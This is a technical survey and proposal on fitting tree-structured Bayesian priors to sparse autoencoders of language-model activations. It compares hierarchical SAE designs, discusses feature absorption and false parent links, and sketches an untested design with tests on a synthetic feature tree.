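The Gaussian prior keeps a parent, whereas the L1 penalty always removes it here, because a single vector from the origin to $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}_c$ is never longer than two vectors that lead to the same point. A Gaussian prior on dictionary vectors would therefore be an improvement, provided that the prior on strengths doesn't reintroduce the L1 preference. If a child shares its parent's strength, as suggested earlier for breaking the tie in bit cost, all the rows have the same prior on codes, so only the dictionary prior distinguishes them.

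But neither choice recovers $\mathbf{g}$. The average weights all children equally, regardless of frequency, so dividing "question mark" into ten rare children would pull the parent vector towards question marks. More data wouldn't correct this, because the likelihood is the same for every $\mathbf{v}$.

### When layered models are identifiable

Some models with several layers of hidden variables have identifiability theorems. *Bayesian Pyramids* (Gu and Dunson, 2021) covers discrete data such as survey answers. In its model, the observed variables form the bottom layer, each layer above is smaller, and the top layer is a single discrete variable. Arrows run only downwards between neighbouring layers, and the model learns which arrows exist. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) extends the approach to other types of data, using several layers of binary hidden variables. Its conditions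 for identifiability also require each layer to be smaller than the one below. Theorems of this type typically require each layer to contain several variables that depend on only one variable in the layer above, so that the correlations among them reveal that variable.

Activations fail the size condition at the first hidden layer. For Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary of 65,536 latents would make that layer 28 times larger than the observed one. One way around this is to use sparsity to learn the dictionary with an SAE, then fit a pyramid to the binary record of which latents are active. There are presumably fewer general features than specific ones, so the upper layers could shrink as required. But this approach would treat the binary values as observed data, even though the SAE inferred them and may already have absorbed the general features into more specific ones.

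The upper variables of a pyramid also have no dictionary vectors of their own. A "punctuation" variable would make the comma latent more likely to fire without adding $\mathbf{g}$ to the reconstruction, so recovering it wouldn't separate $\mathbf{g}$ from $\mathbf{s}$. But a pyramid lets a variable have several parents, which a tree doesn't. A comma can be both a punctuation mark and a clause boundary, and neither category contains the other. If a language model has features for all three, a tree has to drop the comma's link to one of its parents, so it can't match the true structure however much data there is.

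## How well do autoencoders learn a tree without a Bayesian prior?

Several sparse autoencoders already learn trees of features through ordinary gradient training and hand-written rules, without a probability distribution over trees. A Bayesian prior would have to outperform these methods to justify its added complexity. Some of their rules serve the same function as parts of a prior.

### Penalising a child without its parent

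The oldest of these rules predates SAEs. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arranged dictionary vectors in a tree and required that a code use a vector only if it also uses all of that vector's ancestors. To encourage this, they group each node with all its descendants and replace the L1 penalty with

$$\Omega(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_g \omega_g \lVert \mathbf{z}_g \rVert,$$

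where $\mathbf{z}_g$ holds the entries of the code that belong to group $g$, and $\omega_g$ is a weight. The comma latent belongs to its own group and to its parent's group. When it is on, the parent's group is already nonzero, so switching on the parent too adds only 0.41 to the penalty, compared with 1 under L1.

The table gives the penalties for a comma, with all weights equal to 1, Euclidean norms and dictionary vectors of length one.

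| Code for a comma | L1 penalty | Tree-structured penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation latent and comma latent | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| One merged latent, placed below punctuation | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| One merged latent, placed at the top level | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The tree-structured penalty penalizes absorption more than the faithful code, but only while the merged latent stays below the punctuation latent in the tree. If the tree has a spare place at the top level, the merged latent can move there and avoid the extra penalty. It can avoid the extra penalty from the parent-gated prior in the same way.

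The penalty is convex, and Jenatton and colleagues found an algorithm that handles it with about as much computation as L1. They learned dictionaries of image patches and topic hierarchies from text, and presented the method as an alternative to the nCRP topic model. However, they fixed the shape of the tree in advance. *Network Flow Algorithms for Structured Sparsity* (2010) took a step towards learning the shape by pruning a larger tree. For some dictionary sizes between 30 and 400 vectors, the pruned trees removed noise from image patches better than a flat dictionary or a fixed tree.

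### Encoding one feature at a time

The matching-pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* changes the encoder instead of the penalty. It picks the dictionary vector that has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that vector's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, which is orthogonal to the vector just chosen. If the first step accounts for the punctuation part of a comma's activation, the next step can find the part specific to commas.

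This suits a dictionary in which vectors at different levels of the hierarchy are orthogonal, but vectors at the same level may overlap. The paper calls this property conditional orthogonality. The model has no parent links, so a researcher has to look for the hierarchy after training.

The main test used a synthetic tree of 11 parents, three of which had three children each. The correlation between siblings ranged from 0 to 0.9. At correlations of 0 and 0.3, the matching-pursuit SAE recovered the dictionary and the codes exactly. Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents, and the Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption in only some runs. At higher correlations, the matching-pursuit SAE kept the levels separate but lost some of the similarity between siblings.

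The synthetic data discouraged absorption because parent and child strengths varied independently, with a standard deviation of a sixth of their mean. Two orthogonal vectors fit both strengths exactly in two steps, but one merged vector can't. The encoder itself doesn't prevent absorption. If the dictionary contains $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{s}$ and a merged vector of length one, a comma's dot product is 1.41 with the merged vector and 1 with each of the others. The encoder therefore picks the merged vector first, which leaves nothing for $\mathbf{g}$ or $\mathbf{s}$ to fit.

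On four image models, the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed activations better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Its error also kept falling when it took more steps than in training, whereas a TopK SAE's error can rise. The language experiments used only a four-layer model trained on children's stories, and didn't test whether general latents stay active.

### Gating children by their parents

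A stricter approach is to compute a child only when its parent is active. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, do this with a mixture of experts, a design that runs only a few of its many small subnetworks on each input. The top level is a TopK SAE with 32 active latents. Each of its latents has its own small SAE, which works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and contains 16 or 64 child latents. When a parent fires, its small SAE keeps one child:

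$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{active parents}} \big( z_j \mathbf{d}_j + \text{contribution of one child of } j \big)$$

The autoencoder adds the child's vector to the parent's, so it represents "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The loss is the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the reconstruction from parents alone, with a small sparsity penalty and a small penalty for overlap between parents.

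Muchane and colleagues trained a hierarchical SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a standard TopK SAE at every dictionary size, and one version matched a standard SAE that used four times as much computation. Its feature absorption was also lower and grew more slowly with dictionary size.

They also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. These sets differed 14–20% less than in the standard SAE, depending on the language pair, so the model relied less on separate latents for, say, English and French full stops.

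The reconstruction comparison somewhat favors the gated model, because it can have 64 active latents on a token and the standard SAE can have only 32. But a child latent carries less information, since choosing one of 16 children takes 4 bits and choosing one of 16,384 latents in a flat dictionary takes 14.

Under the rule of one child per parent, exactly one child is always active, so the data don't determine how to divide a comma's vector between parent and child. Even a weight of 0.1 on the parents' own error can then determine the split. If strengths are constant, that error is smallest when the parent's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors. For the punctuation family in which 40% of marks are commas, the parent would contain $\mathbf{g}+0.4\mathbf{s}$, which is feature hedging.

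*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) extends the gate to more levels and lets several children be active at once. The SAE divides its latents into two or four layers, and each latent below the first layer has a parent in an earlier layer or is attached directly to the root. A latent's activation is zero whenever its parent is off. The loss sums the reconstruction error of each prefix (the first layer, the first two layers, and so on), so it is a Matryoshka loss with parent links. In the four-layer version, the prefixes contain 1,536, 4,608, 13,824 and 24,576 latents.

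A gate ensures only that the parent's activation is above zero. If a comma latent contains $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$ and the punctuation latent fires at 0.01, the pair satisfies the gate, even though the comma latent represents almost all of the punctuation feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this soft absorption, in which a parent's activation falls as its child's rises. The paper compares several SAEs on visual data, including Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and mixture-of-experts designs, and finds that both ordinary and soft absorption systematically damage the hierarchies. The separate error for each layer in a Tree SAE should discourage soft absorption, because a parent that barely fires leaves a large error in its own layer.

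### Learning who the parents are

In the mixture-of-experts model, every parent has the same number of children and keeps them throughout training. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, instead learn the links between four SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each SAE reconstructs the whole activation alone. A latent at one level can have several children at the next, and an extra loss ties its contribution to the sum of theirs:

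$$0.01\,\Big\lVert z_p \mathbf{d}_p - \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{children of } p} z_c \mathbf{d}_c \Big\rVert^2$$

Training also replaces a random 5% of parents' contributions with the sum of their children's contributions. Every 5,000 steps, it reassigns each latent to the parent one level up whose encoder vector is most similar to its own. It leaves the 20% of latents with the weakest matches outside the tree.

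The children in this tree copy their parents' general direction rather than refining it as coarse-to-fine features should. Suppose the parent contributes the general direction $\mathbf{g}$ on a comma. The squared difference between the parent's and child's contributions is 1 if the child contributes $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$ and 2 if it contributes only $\mathbf{s}$, so the extra loss favors children that include $\mathbf{g}$. They would need to include it even without this loss, because each level has to reconstruct the comma without the levels above. The tree therefore consists of feature splits, similar to tree-structured stick-breaking, where each child's vector is a noisy copy of its parent's.

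For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained four SAEs separately and linked them afterwards by the same similarity rule. They trained both versions on 100 million activations with about 50 active latents per level.

| Activations | Parent on when child is on, joint training | Parent on when child is on, linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 75% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% |
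| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% |

Joint training helps in every case, but a child feature still fires without its parent at least a fifth of the time in Gemma-2-2B and most of the time in Qwen3-4B. Luo and colleagues don't know whether these failures come from the method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

Absorption also fell, although the model wasn't designed to reduce it. At 16,384 latents, the model's absorption score was 0.078, compared with 0.156 for the separately trained SAE. At 2,048 latents, both scores were under 0.02. The other benchmark scores showed small gains and losses.

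They also measured how often a parent's on/off state differed from a prediction based on its children, namely that the parent is on if any child is. Lower is better:

| Version | Mismatches |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |
| Joint training without the extra loss | 29.7 |
| Tree fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| Every latent forced to have a parent | 24.0 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
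| No random replacement | 22.2 |
| Full method | 21.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the extra loss. Revising the tree during training and leaving some latents outside it also help. A nonparametric tree prior would do both, so the results mildly support those two features of it.

Tree SAEs choose parents differently. During training, Cao and colleagues add up the loss on the tokens where each parent fires and call the total $C_p$. They then hand out places for children one at a time, always to the parent with the largest

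$$\frac{C_p}{k_p+1},$$

where $k_p$ is the number of children the parent has received so far. This is the D'Hondt method, which many countries use to allocate seats in parliament, with accumulated loss in place of votes. Parents that fire often or reconstruct badly get more children. Only dead children actually move, meaning those that haven't fired for 10 million tokens. The first reassignment comes after 3,000 steps, and later ones are further apart. Halfway through training, any children that are still dead move to the root, where they can fire freely.

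In a test with four layers and an L0 of 32, reassignment reduced the share of dead latents in the third layer from 8% to almost zero. That test used an auxiliary loss in every layer. The main experiments used one only in the first layer to improve reconstruction, although this leaves more latents dead. Cao and colleagues list the number of dead latents as a limitation and suggest that a softer gate might help.

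### False parents

The usual way to find a latent's parent in a trained SAE is to look for another latent that is on almost every time the first one is. Cao and colleagues show that latents paired this way can be unrelated. One of their latents fires mainly on time words such as "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. The co-activation test gives it three children. Two cover narrower kinds of time expression, but the third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The test includes the third because it counts any activation above zero, and the time latent also fires on those political words, though so weakly that the activation probably means nothing.

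Latents that fire very often cause a similar problem. One latent with no apparent meaning fired on 20% of tokens, and its dictionary vector was close to the first principal component of the activations. Many narrow latents fired only when this one did, so the test classified it as their parent.

To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues add a reconstruction test. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the tokens on which the child fires. The probe's weight vector $\mathbf{d}^*$ stands for the true direction of the child's concept. The score of a pair is the smaller of two dot products:

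$$\min\big(\mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{child}},\ \mathbf{d}^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_{\text{parent}}\big)$$

A high score means that both vectors contribute to the child's concept. The two genuine time children score well, and the political one scores much lower. The test needs to be used together with co-activation because it can pick the wrong parent. For example, a latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", aligned better with the Monday probe than the time latent did.

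The score also depends on how the probe is trained. If we ignore other features, commas lie at $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$, other punctuation marks at $\mathbf{g}$, and non-punctuation tokens at zero. A probe defined as the average comma minus the average of all other tokens is about $0.94\,\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$, which gives the punctuation latent a good score. But a probe trained to separate commas from all other tokens by the widest margin points along $\mathbf{s}$ alone, and the punctuation latent then scores zero even though it is the correct parent. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against a pair than a high score is for it.

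Cao and colleagues argue that their training loss produces pairs that pass this test. Their proof covers one parent and one child, and in that case the loss is lowest when the parent's vector contains the child's whole concept. The child's vector is then orthogonal to the concept, and the score is zero. A parent with several children can't match all of them at once, which is probably why this doesn't usually happen in practice.

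A prior that only gates switches would not avoid false parents either. If a parent is always on when a child is on, attaching the child to it saves $\log_2(1/p)$ bits each time the child fires, where $p$ is the fraction of tokens on which the parent fires. The meaningless latent, which fires on 20% of tokens, would save 2.3 bits, and the punctuation latent, which fires on 10%, would save 3.3, so the comma latent would still go under the right parent. But a latent with no real parent would go under the meaningless one instead of staying at the top level.

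Inferring the switches would help with the time latent if its weak activation on "Republican" hardly improves the reconstruction. Switching it on there would then take more bits than it saves, so leaving it off would have higher posterior probability, and this would remove the evidence for the false link. This wouldn't work for the very common latent if that latent contributes a lot to the reconstruction, as its closeness to the first principal component suggests.

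### Comparisons on the same activations

Cao and colleagues compared Tree, Matryoshka, matching-pursuit and TopK SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. Each had 24,576 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. The L0 ranged from 32 to 80 for the Tree, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs, while the matching-pursuit SAE had only an upper limit on the number of active latents.

Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similarly low absorption and splitting, well below the TopK SAE. The matching-pursuit SAE was worse than TopK on both measures, even though it recovered the synthetic tree exactly. It was also harder to interpret. This could be because merged vectors save steps when the number of steps is limited. The matching-pursuit SAE still had the best reconstruction, followed by the Tree SAE.

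The Tree SAE's clearest advantage was in the number of valid parent–child pairs. Cao and colleagues tested 100 parents per SAE and counted a pair as valid if both dictionary vectors were among the five that best matched the child's probe. The Tree SAE had substantially more valid pairs than the others, whether the researchers used its own links or searched for pairs by co-activation. This result warrants some caution because they designed both the measure and the SAE around the same definition of a parent. Even so, some of the Tree SAE's own links failed the test. Its advantage over the Matryoshka SAE in absorption and splitting appeared with a dictionary of about 6,000 latents but had mostly disappeared at 49,000.

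Siblings in the Tree SAE fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to represent different cases of the parent rather than duplicate each other. Training took under three hours on one A100 GPU. At least at this scale, the Tree SAE is therefore a strong alternative to a tree prior and takes little compute to train. Luo et al. and Muchane et al. used different layers, data and baselines, so their numbers can't be ranked against these.

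### Which rules would a prior replace?

Most of the hand-written rules have a counterpart in a tree prior, but a prior would change some of them much more than others.

| Rule | Counterpart in a tree prior | Effect of using the prior |
|---|---|---|
| A child fires only with its parent | Parent-gated switches, or a beta diffusion tree without stopping | None, since a prior probability of zero is the same gate |
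| Each active parent has exactly one active child | One step along an nCRP path | With a switch for each child, a parent could have none or several |
| Parents with more loss get more children | The rate at which nodes open new branches | Busy parents would get far fewer extra children |
| Each latent joins the most similar parent | The choice of branch | Fit to the data would replace vector similarity |
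| 20% of latents stay outside the tree | The chance of a new top-level branch | The data would influence the share |
| Each level has a fixed L0 | How often each switch is on | Learned frequencies would replace the limits |
| Every level has its own reconstruction error | None | The rule would disappear unless someone added it back |

A Tree SAE and the nCRP can allocate children very differently. In a Tree SAE, a parent with ten times the accumulated loss is allocated about ten times as many children. In the nCRP with $\gamma=1$, a node visited by ten times as many data points has only about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ more children on average. The data can override this prior expectation, and with hundreds of millions of tokens they probably would. But the accumulated loss measures only how much error is left, whereas a posterior would also depend on whether another child could reduce it.

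These SAEs have no real equivalent of the nCRP's preference for popular branches. Given a punctuation mark, a prior with learned frequencies would impose a penalty of 1.3 bits for a comma and 4.3 bits for a semicolon, so the semicolon, being rarer, would need stronger evidence. The two count equally in a TopK SAE, since each takes up one of the K places.

A prior might make little difference to the choice of parents. Luo and colleagues got nearly the same results using co-activation, encoder similarity and decoder similarity. If the data clearly favor one parent, adding popularity to the score will rarely change the choice.

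The table below lists what the designers still set by hand.

| SAE | Levels | Latents per level | Active latents | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 4 | 2,048; 4,096; 8,192; 16,384 | 50 per level | 20% outside the tree, 5% random replacement |
| Cao and colleagues, four layers | 4 | 1,536; 3,072; 9,216; 10,752 | 21, 5, 4 and 2 at the lowest L0 | a parent must fire at least once per 50,000 tokens |
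| Muchane and colleagues, one version | 2 | about 16,000 parents with 16 children each | 32 parents with one child each | four-dimensional subspaces |

To set the number of active latents per layer in the Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues first trained a Matryoshka SAE, measured how many latents were active in each group, and rounded the averages. Learned switch frequencies would make that step unnecessary. Tree-structured stick-breaking would also remove the fixed depth, which Luo and colleagues name as a limitation of their model. The widths would remain as upper limits in a truncated tree.

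The separate reconstruction error for each level is the hardest rule to drop, because it requires the parents to be useful without their children and a prior on switches does not. A parent gate alone makes the faithful code and the merged one about equally probable, so a tree prior without this error would need something else to favor the faithful code.

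## How could a tree-structured prior be fitted to model activations and tested?

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an attempt to fit a nested Chinese restaurant process (nCRP) or a hierarchical Indian buffet process (IBP) to a language model's activations. Of the projects that come close, a few combine a tree prior with a neural encoder but use other data, and others put a Bayesian prior on an SAE but without a tree. Their results suggest what a combined method should keep and where it would probably fail.

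### Autoencoders with a tree prior

The nearest precedent is VAE-nCRP, the model in *Nonparametric Variational Auto-encoders for Hierarchical Representation Learning*. Its inputs are activations from an image neural network, which turns one video frame every five seconds into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder compresses this vector to 48 numbers. Each node of the tree has a 48-dimensional vector that is a noisy copy of its parent's, and each frame's code is a noisy copy of the vector at one leaf. Each frame uses only one path through the tree, but different frames of the same video can use different paths.

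Training alternates between the network and the tree. A leaf splits if its frames are too spread out, and disappears if it holds too few of them. A validation set determines both thresholds. After training on 1,241 videos, the model correctly labeled the event in 42.4% of test frames, compared with 39.1% for an autoencoder with a flat mixture of Gaussians and 34.9% for k-means clustering. It beat both on only eight of the 15 event types.

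The paper also reports a better test likelihood than an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE). However, that number includes only the reconstruction term, not the KL divergence from the prior, so it doesn't show that the tree describes the codes well. *Hierarchically Clustered Representation Learning* (Shin, Song and Moon, 2019) estimates negative log likelihoods for several models, including its own, HCRL. Lower is better, and both tree models have four levels.

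| Data | Ordinary VAE | VAE-nCRP | HCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 231 | 721 | 204 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 1,960 | 2,951 | 1,849 |
| Reuters news | 2,559 | 2,646 | 2,535 |
| Newsgroup posts | 2,736 | 2,714 | 2,703 |

VAE-nCRP did worse than a model with no tree on three of the four datasets. Shin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that only the leaves generate data, so the data affect an inner node only through its children. The second is that all clusters share one variance, set by hand. In their plot of the Reuters codes, the inner nodes bunched together in the middle.

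HCRL fixes both problems. As in hierarchical LDA, it draws a path for each input and then a level on that path. The node at that level generates the code from a Gaussian with its own mean and variance. HCRL matched human-made category trees better than VAE-nCRP did, with F-scores of 0.225 against 0.201, 0.455 against 0.413, and 0.601 against 0.558, although the 95% intervals overlap on the two text datasets.

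A nonparametric prior did not guarantee a better fit. An infinite mixture of VAEs, which has no tree, also did worse than the ordinary VAE on three of the four datasets. For activations, the most useful idea in HCRL is that inner nodes should explain data directly. But HCRL assigns each input to a single node, so the mean of a comma node would have to include the punctuation direction.

### Autoencoders with on/off switches

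The IBP has also appeared in neural models, but under conditions that don't suit SAEs. *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling* (Zhang, 2022) uses it to choose the number of dimensions in a nonlinear model, and reports better test performance than earlier latent variable models on synthetic, biological and text data. It fits the model with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which would be slow on hundreds of millions of tokens. *Variational Bayesian Sequence-to-Sequence Networks for Memory-Efficient Sign Language Translation* (2021) puts the stick-breaking form of the IBP inside a translation network, but caps the number of features at the input dimension to avoid an overcomplete code. SAEs are overcomplete by design, and for Gemma-2-2B that cap would allow only 2,304 latents.

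*Concept Modeling with Superwords* (2012) describes a model with switches at two levels. The upper switches determine which concepts a document contains, and the lower ones determine which words belong to each concept. The paper warns that this prior is only weakly identifiable, because different combinations of upper and lower probabilities give the same likelihood. For example, a child is on 4% of the time if its parent is on 10% of the time and the child is on in 40% of those cases, or if the parent is on 5% of the time and the child is on in 80% of those cases. If every parent has its own dictionary vector, the activations provide separate evidence about when the parent is on.

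*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) fits binary codes to a language model's hidden states. The codes have no tree structure, but because they are binary, they can be used to calculate the entropy of a set of hidden states, which is useful for comparing models by likelihood.

### What happened when SAEs became variational

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced each latent's value with a random draw from a Gaussian of variance 1 and added a penalty for its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian. With the variance fixed, this penalty is half the sum of the squared means. It shrinks latents towards zero but doesn't make them exactly zero. On its own it did not produce sparse codes, so Baker and Li applied TopK after adding the noise.

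This variational SAE was compared with an ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-70M, using 2,048 latents with 64 to 512 active at a time. At every sparsity, the language model predicted worse from the variational SAE's reconstructions, and far more of the variational SAE's latents were dead. In one comparison, it had 1,227 live latents and the ordinary SAE had 6,970. The second number exceeds the stated dictionary size, so the ratio is unreliable, but the benchmark runs also show more dead latents in the variational SAE.

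The variational SAE scored higher on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, which Baker and Li interpret as a sign of more independent features. Chanin's 2026 audit found these two metrics unreliable, so the gains are weak evidence.

Baker and Li attribute the dead latents to the KL penalty, which also shrinks latents that TopK didn't select. The noise probably contributes too. When TopK selects 64 of 2,048 latents, noise alone lifts about 64 of them above 1.86. A latent with a mean of 1 would exceed that threshold only about 20% of the time. Reliable selection would require a mean of about 4, which has a KL penalty of 8. A better design would apply noise to the decision about whether a latent is on, and leave latents that are clearly off at zero.

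Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, a post in a forum series on structured priors for SAEs. They used crosscoders, SAE-like models that connect activations from different layers. With a standard Gaussian prior, the median latent fired on 87% of inputs and the reconstruction score was 0.69, compared with 0.94 under an L1 penalty.

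Li and colleagues' structured alternative penalizes differences between latents that a graph links. It reached 0.93 without an L1 penalty, but about 85% of its latents were dead. The graph came from a separate sentence-embedding model, so the crosscoder didn't learn it. The penalty is also symmetric, so it describes parent-child relationships poorly. If "punctuation mark" and "comma" are linked, the penalty applies on every full stop, where the parent should fire and the child shouldn't. Li and colleagues also describe a hierarchical "Ladder SAE", but had no results for it yet.

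### A likelihood for activations

Priors over switches need a likelihood that connects them to activations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* derives a suitable one from latent Dirichlet allocation. Its data are embeddings, each representing a whole document as one vector. The model replaces a document's words with many small contributions, each with a topic, a direction near that topic's vector, and a random strength. The embedding is the sum of these contributions plus Gaussian noise.

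As the contributions become smaller and more numerous, the sum approaches

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_k a_k \mathbf{d}_k + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \qquad a_k \ge 0,$$

where $a_k$ is the total strength of topic $k$. This gives the squared error in the SAE loss. If the total strength has an exponential prior and every way of dividing it among the topics is equally likely, the most probable solution minimises the L1 loss.

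With the prior in this derivation, the most probable solutions are sparse, but typical random draws are spread across many topics. If we divide the total strength at random among 65,536 topics, the largest gets about 0.02% on average. A method that uses the whole posterior should therefore keep this likelihood but use a prior with a variable that turns each topic on or off. The derivation also assumes independent topics, and the paper lists hierarchical topic models as future work.

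A language model rated how well the words fit together in each of 50 topics made by grouping SAE latents. The average rating over five text collections was 77 out of 100, compared with 70 for the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, it was 71 compared with 60. But the grouping happens after training, and none of the eight was a tree model, so these results provide little evidence about learned hierarchies.

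### Neighbouring tokens are not exchangeable

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for a collection of abstracts, but not for consecutive tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that earlier context explains most of the variance in an activation, and that the activations' intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of directions needed to describe how they vary) rises with position in the text. Later tokens therefore probably need more active features, but a standard SAE and a token-level IBP both assume the same expected number at every position.

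One consequence is overconfidence. If a latent fires on 2,000 consecutive tokens, a token-level prior treats them as 2,000 independent observations, even though they all come from one document.

A prior that ignores the passage also needs many bits to encode slow features. If 1% of all tokens are French, a token-level prior needs 6.6 bits to switch on a "French" latent at each French token, or about 3,300 bits for a 500-token French passage. If each passage has its own feature frequencies, as in the hierarchical beta process, switching on the latent takes almost no bits once the passage is clearly French.

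Passage-level frequencies would also discourage some absorption. Suppose a "French comma" latent replaces the "French" latent on the 4% of tokens that are commas. Recording where "French" is off takes about 0.24 bits per token, or 6 bits per comma. Merging the two latents saves only about 3.3 bits per comma, the earlier estimate for encoding a second strength, so the prior favours keeping "French" on. It doesn't protect a "punctuation mark" latent from absorption, because punctuation rarely lasts more than a token or two.

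Lubana and colleagues take a different approach, Temporal Feature Analysis, in which an attention layer predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens and an SAE encodes the rest. Only the codes for the unpredictable part are independent across tokens under the prior. On Gemma-2-2B, its reconstruction error on web text was 0.139, the same as a BatchTopK SAE's. The codes for the predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing part of the activations, compared with about 0.36 for ordinary SAEs.

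A tree prior could apply to only the unpredictable part of the activations, which would make independence more plausible. But "French" would then be mostly in the predictable part, outside the tree, while its more specific children might be inside. Using passage-level frequencies keeps "French" and its children in the same tree.

### A proposed design

The design below is an untested proposal for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of 65,536 nodes.

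**Likelihood.** As in beta process factor analysis, each activation is a sum of node vectors plus Gaussian noise, and each node has a strength and an on/off switch $z_k$. A model with one Gaussian per node, as in HCRL, would be easier to fit, but it builds absorption into the dictionary.

The likely failure is collapse to the prior, with nearly every latent off. For example, if a latent fires on 0.5% of tokens with strength 1, and strengths have a standard Gaussian prior, switching it on raises the posterior probability only when the noise has a standard deviation below about 0.26 in each direction. Early in training the dictionary is poor, so the model fits most of the activation as noise and rare latents stay off. Holding the noise at a small value for the first few thousand steps should reduce this risk.

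A child's strength is its parent's strength plus a random difference with standard deviation $\tau$, which the model learns for each node. Drawing the two strengths independently would favour merging a parent and child whose strengths are similar. With a noise level of 0.1 and $\tau = 0.2$, separate latents save about 0.65 bits per comma on average compared with merged ones. If the strengths always move together ($\tau = 0$), separate and merged latents use the same number of bits, so this prior will not prevent absorption.

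**Switches.** The switches use a parent gate, with separate frequencies for each passage:

$$P(z_k = 1 \mid z_{\text{parent}(k)} = 1) = \pi_{k,\text{passage}}$$

These frequencies vary around a shared value, and the expected number of active nodes can rise with position. An nCRP path is simpler but would allow only one branch per token. The tree has a maximum depth of four and a maximum total size, but no limit on the number of children per parent.

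Siblings' shares should follow a power law. With ordinary stick-breaking and a concentration of 5, a parent's 40th child gets an average share of 0.014%. If shares are instead proportional to one over the rank, the 40th of 40 children gets 0.58%, about 43 times as much. Dead branches are therefore more likely with ordinary stick-breaking.

The opposite failure is a giant branch where a very common latent becomes the false parent of many unrelated ones. To prevent this, a link should be kept only if removing the parent worsens reconstruction on tokens where the child is active.

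A neural encoder predicts how likely each node is to be on, given that its parent is on. Multiplying these probabilities along the path ensures that a child is never more probable than its parent. One pass through a linear encoder can't separate weak features from interference, so the encoder should run two or three times, each time on what the current reconstruction misses. Running a separate optimisation for every token would be more accurate but much slower.

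The encoder may also ignore its input and predict the prior frequencies for every token. The usual remedy is to increase the weight of the KL term gradually, but Baker and Li did this and still had many dead latents, so it will probably not be enough alone. It should help to start from a trained Matryoshka SAE rather than an ordinary SAE, which would carry over its feature absorption.

**Relaxation.** Gradients can't pass through a hard on/off decision. During training, each switch is therefore a soft value between 0 and 1:

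$$\tilde z_k = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\ell_k + \log u - \log(1-u)}{T}\right)$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the encoder's log odds, $u$ is a uniform random number and $T$ is a temperature. The reconstruction can instead use hard values, with soft values used only for the gradients, but this biases the gradients.

If the temperature $T$ is too high, parents can be barely on, which allows soft absorption. When the log odds are zero, half of all sampled switch values lie between 0.1 and 0.9 at $T = 0.5$, but only 11% do at $T = 0.1$. Lowering $T$ during training and then testing with hard switches would expose the problem.

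The gate also limits false activations. If the encoder gives every unused latent a 0.03% chance of being on, a flat dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 20 false activations per token. A tree with 2,048 top-level nodes has about 0.6 false activations per token at the top level, and lower nodes can fire only when their parents are active.

**Changes to the tree.** Every few thousand steps, the algorithm proposes three kinds of change:

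1. A split adds a child along the main direction of the error that remains on a node's tokens.
2. A merge combines two nodes with similar vectors that fire on the same tokens.
3. A reattachment moves a node under a new parent, subtracts the parent's direction from the node's vector, and switches the parent on wherever the node is on.

Reattachment could repair absorption directly by changing a comma vector from $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$ to $\mathbf{s}$ and switching the punctuation latent back on. A comparison of the old and new trees should use new codes and held-out passages, and treat each passage as one observation.

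Luo and colleagues instead choose parents by vector similarity, which takes less compute. With either method, new branches may die before they learn anything useful. Shin and colleagues handle this by waiting a set number of training passes after each change before pruning or merging anything.

### Testing on a known tree

The first test should use data whose feature hierarchy is known. *SynthSAEBench* provides 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample. 10,880 of the 16,384 features belong to 128 trees in which every parent has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree, so they test whether a model assigns parents to features that have none.

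Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best among the SAEs in the benchmark's own experiments, even though they reconstructed poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed well by fitting interference between overlapping features instead of learning the features. The proposed encoder also makes repeated passes over the remaining error, so it could fail in the same way.

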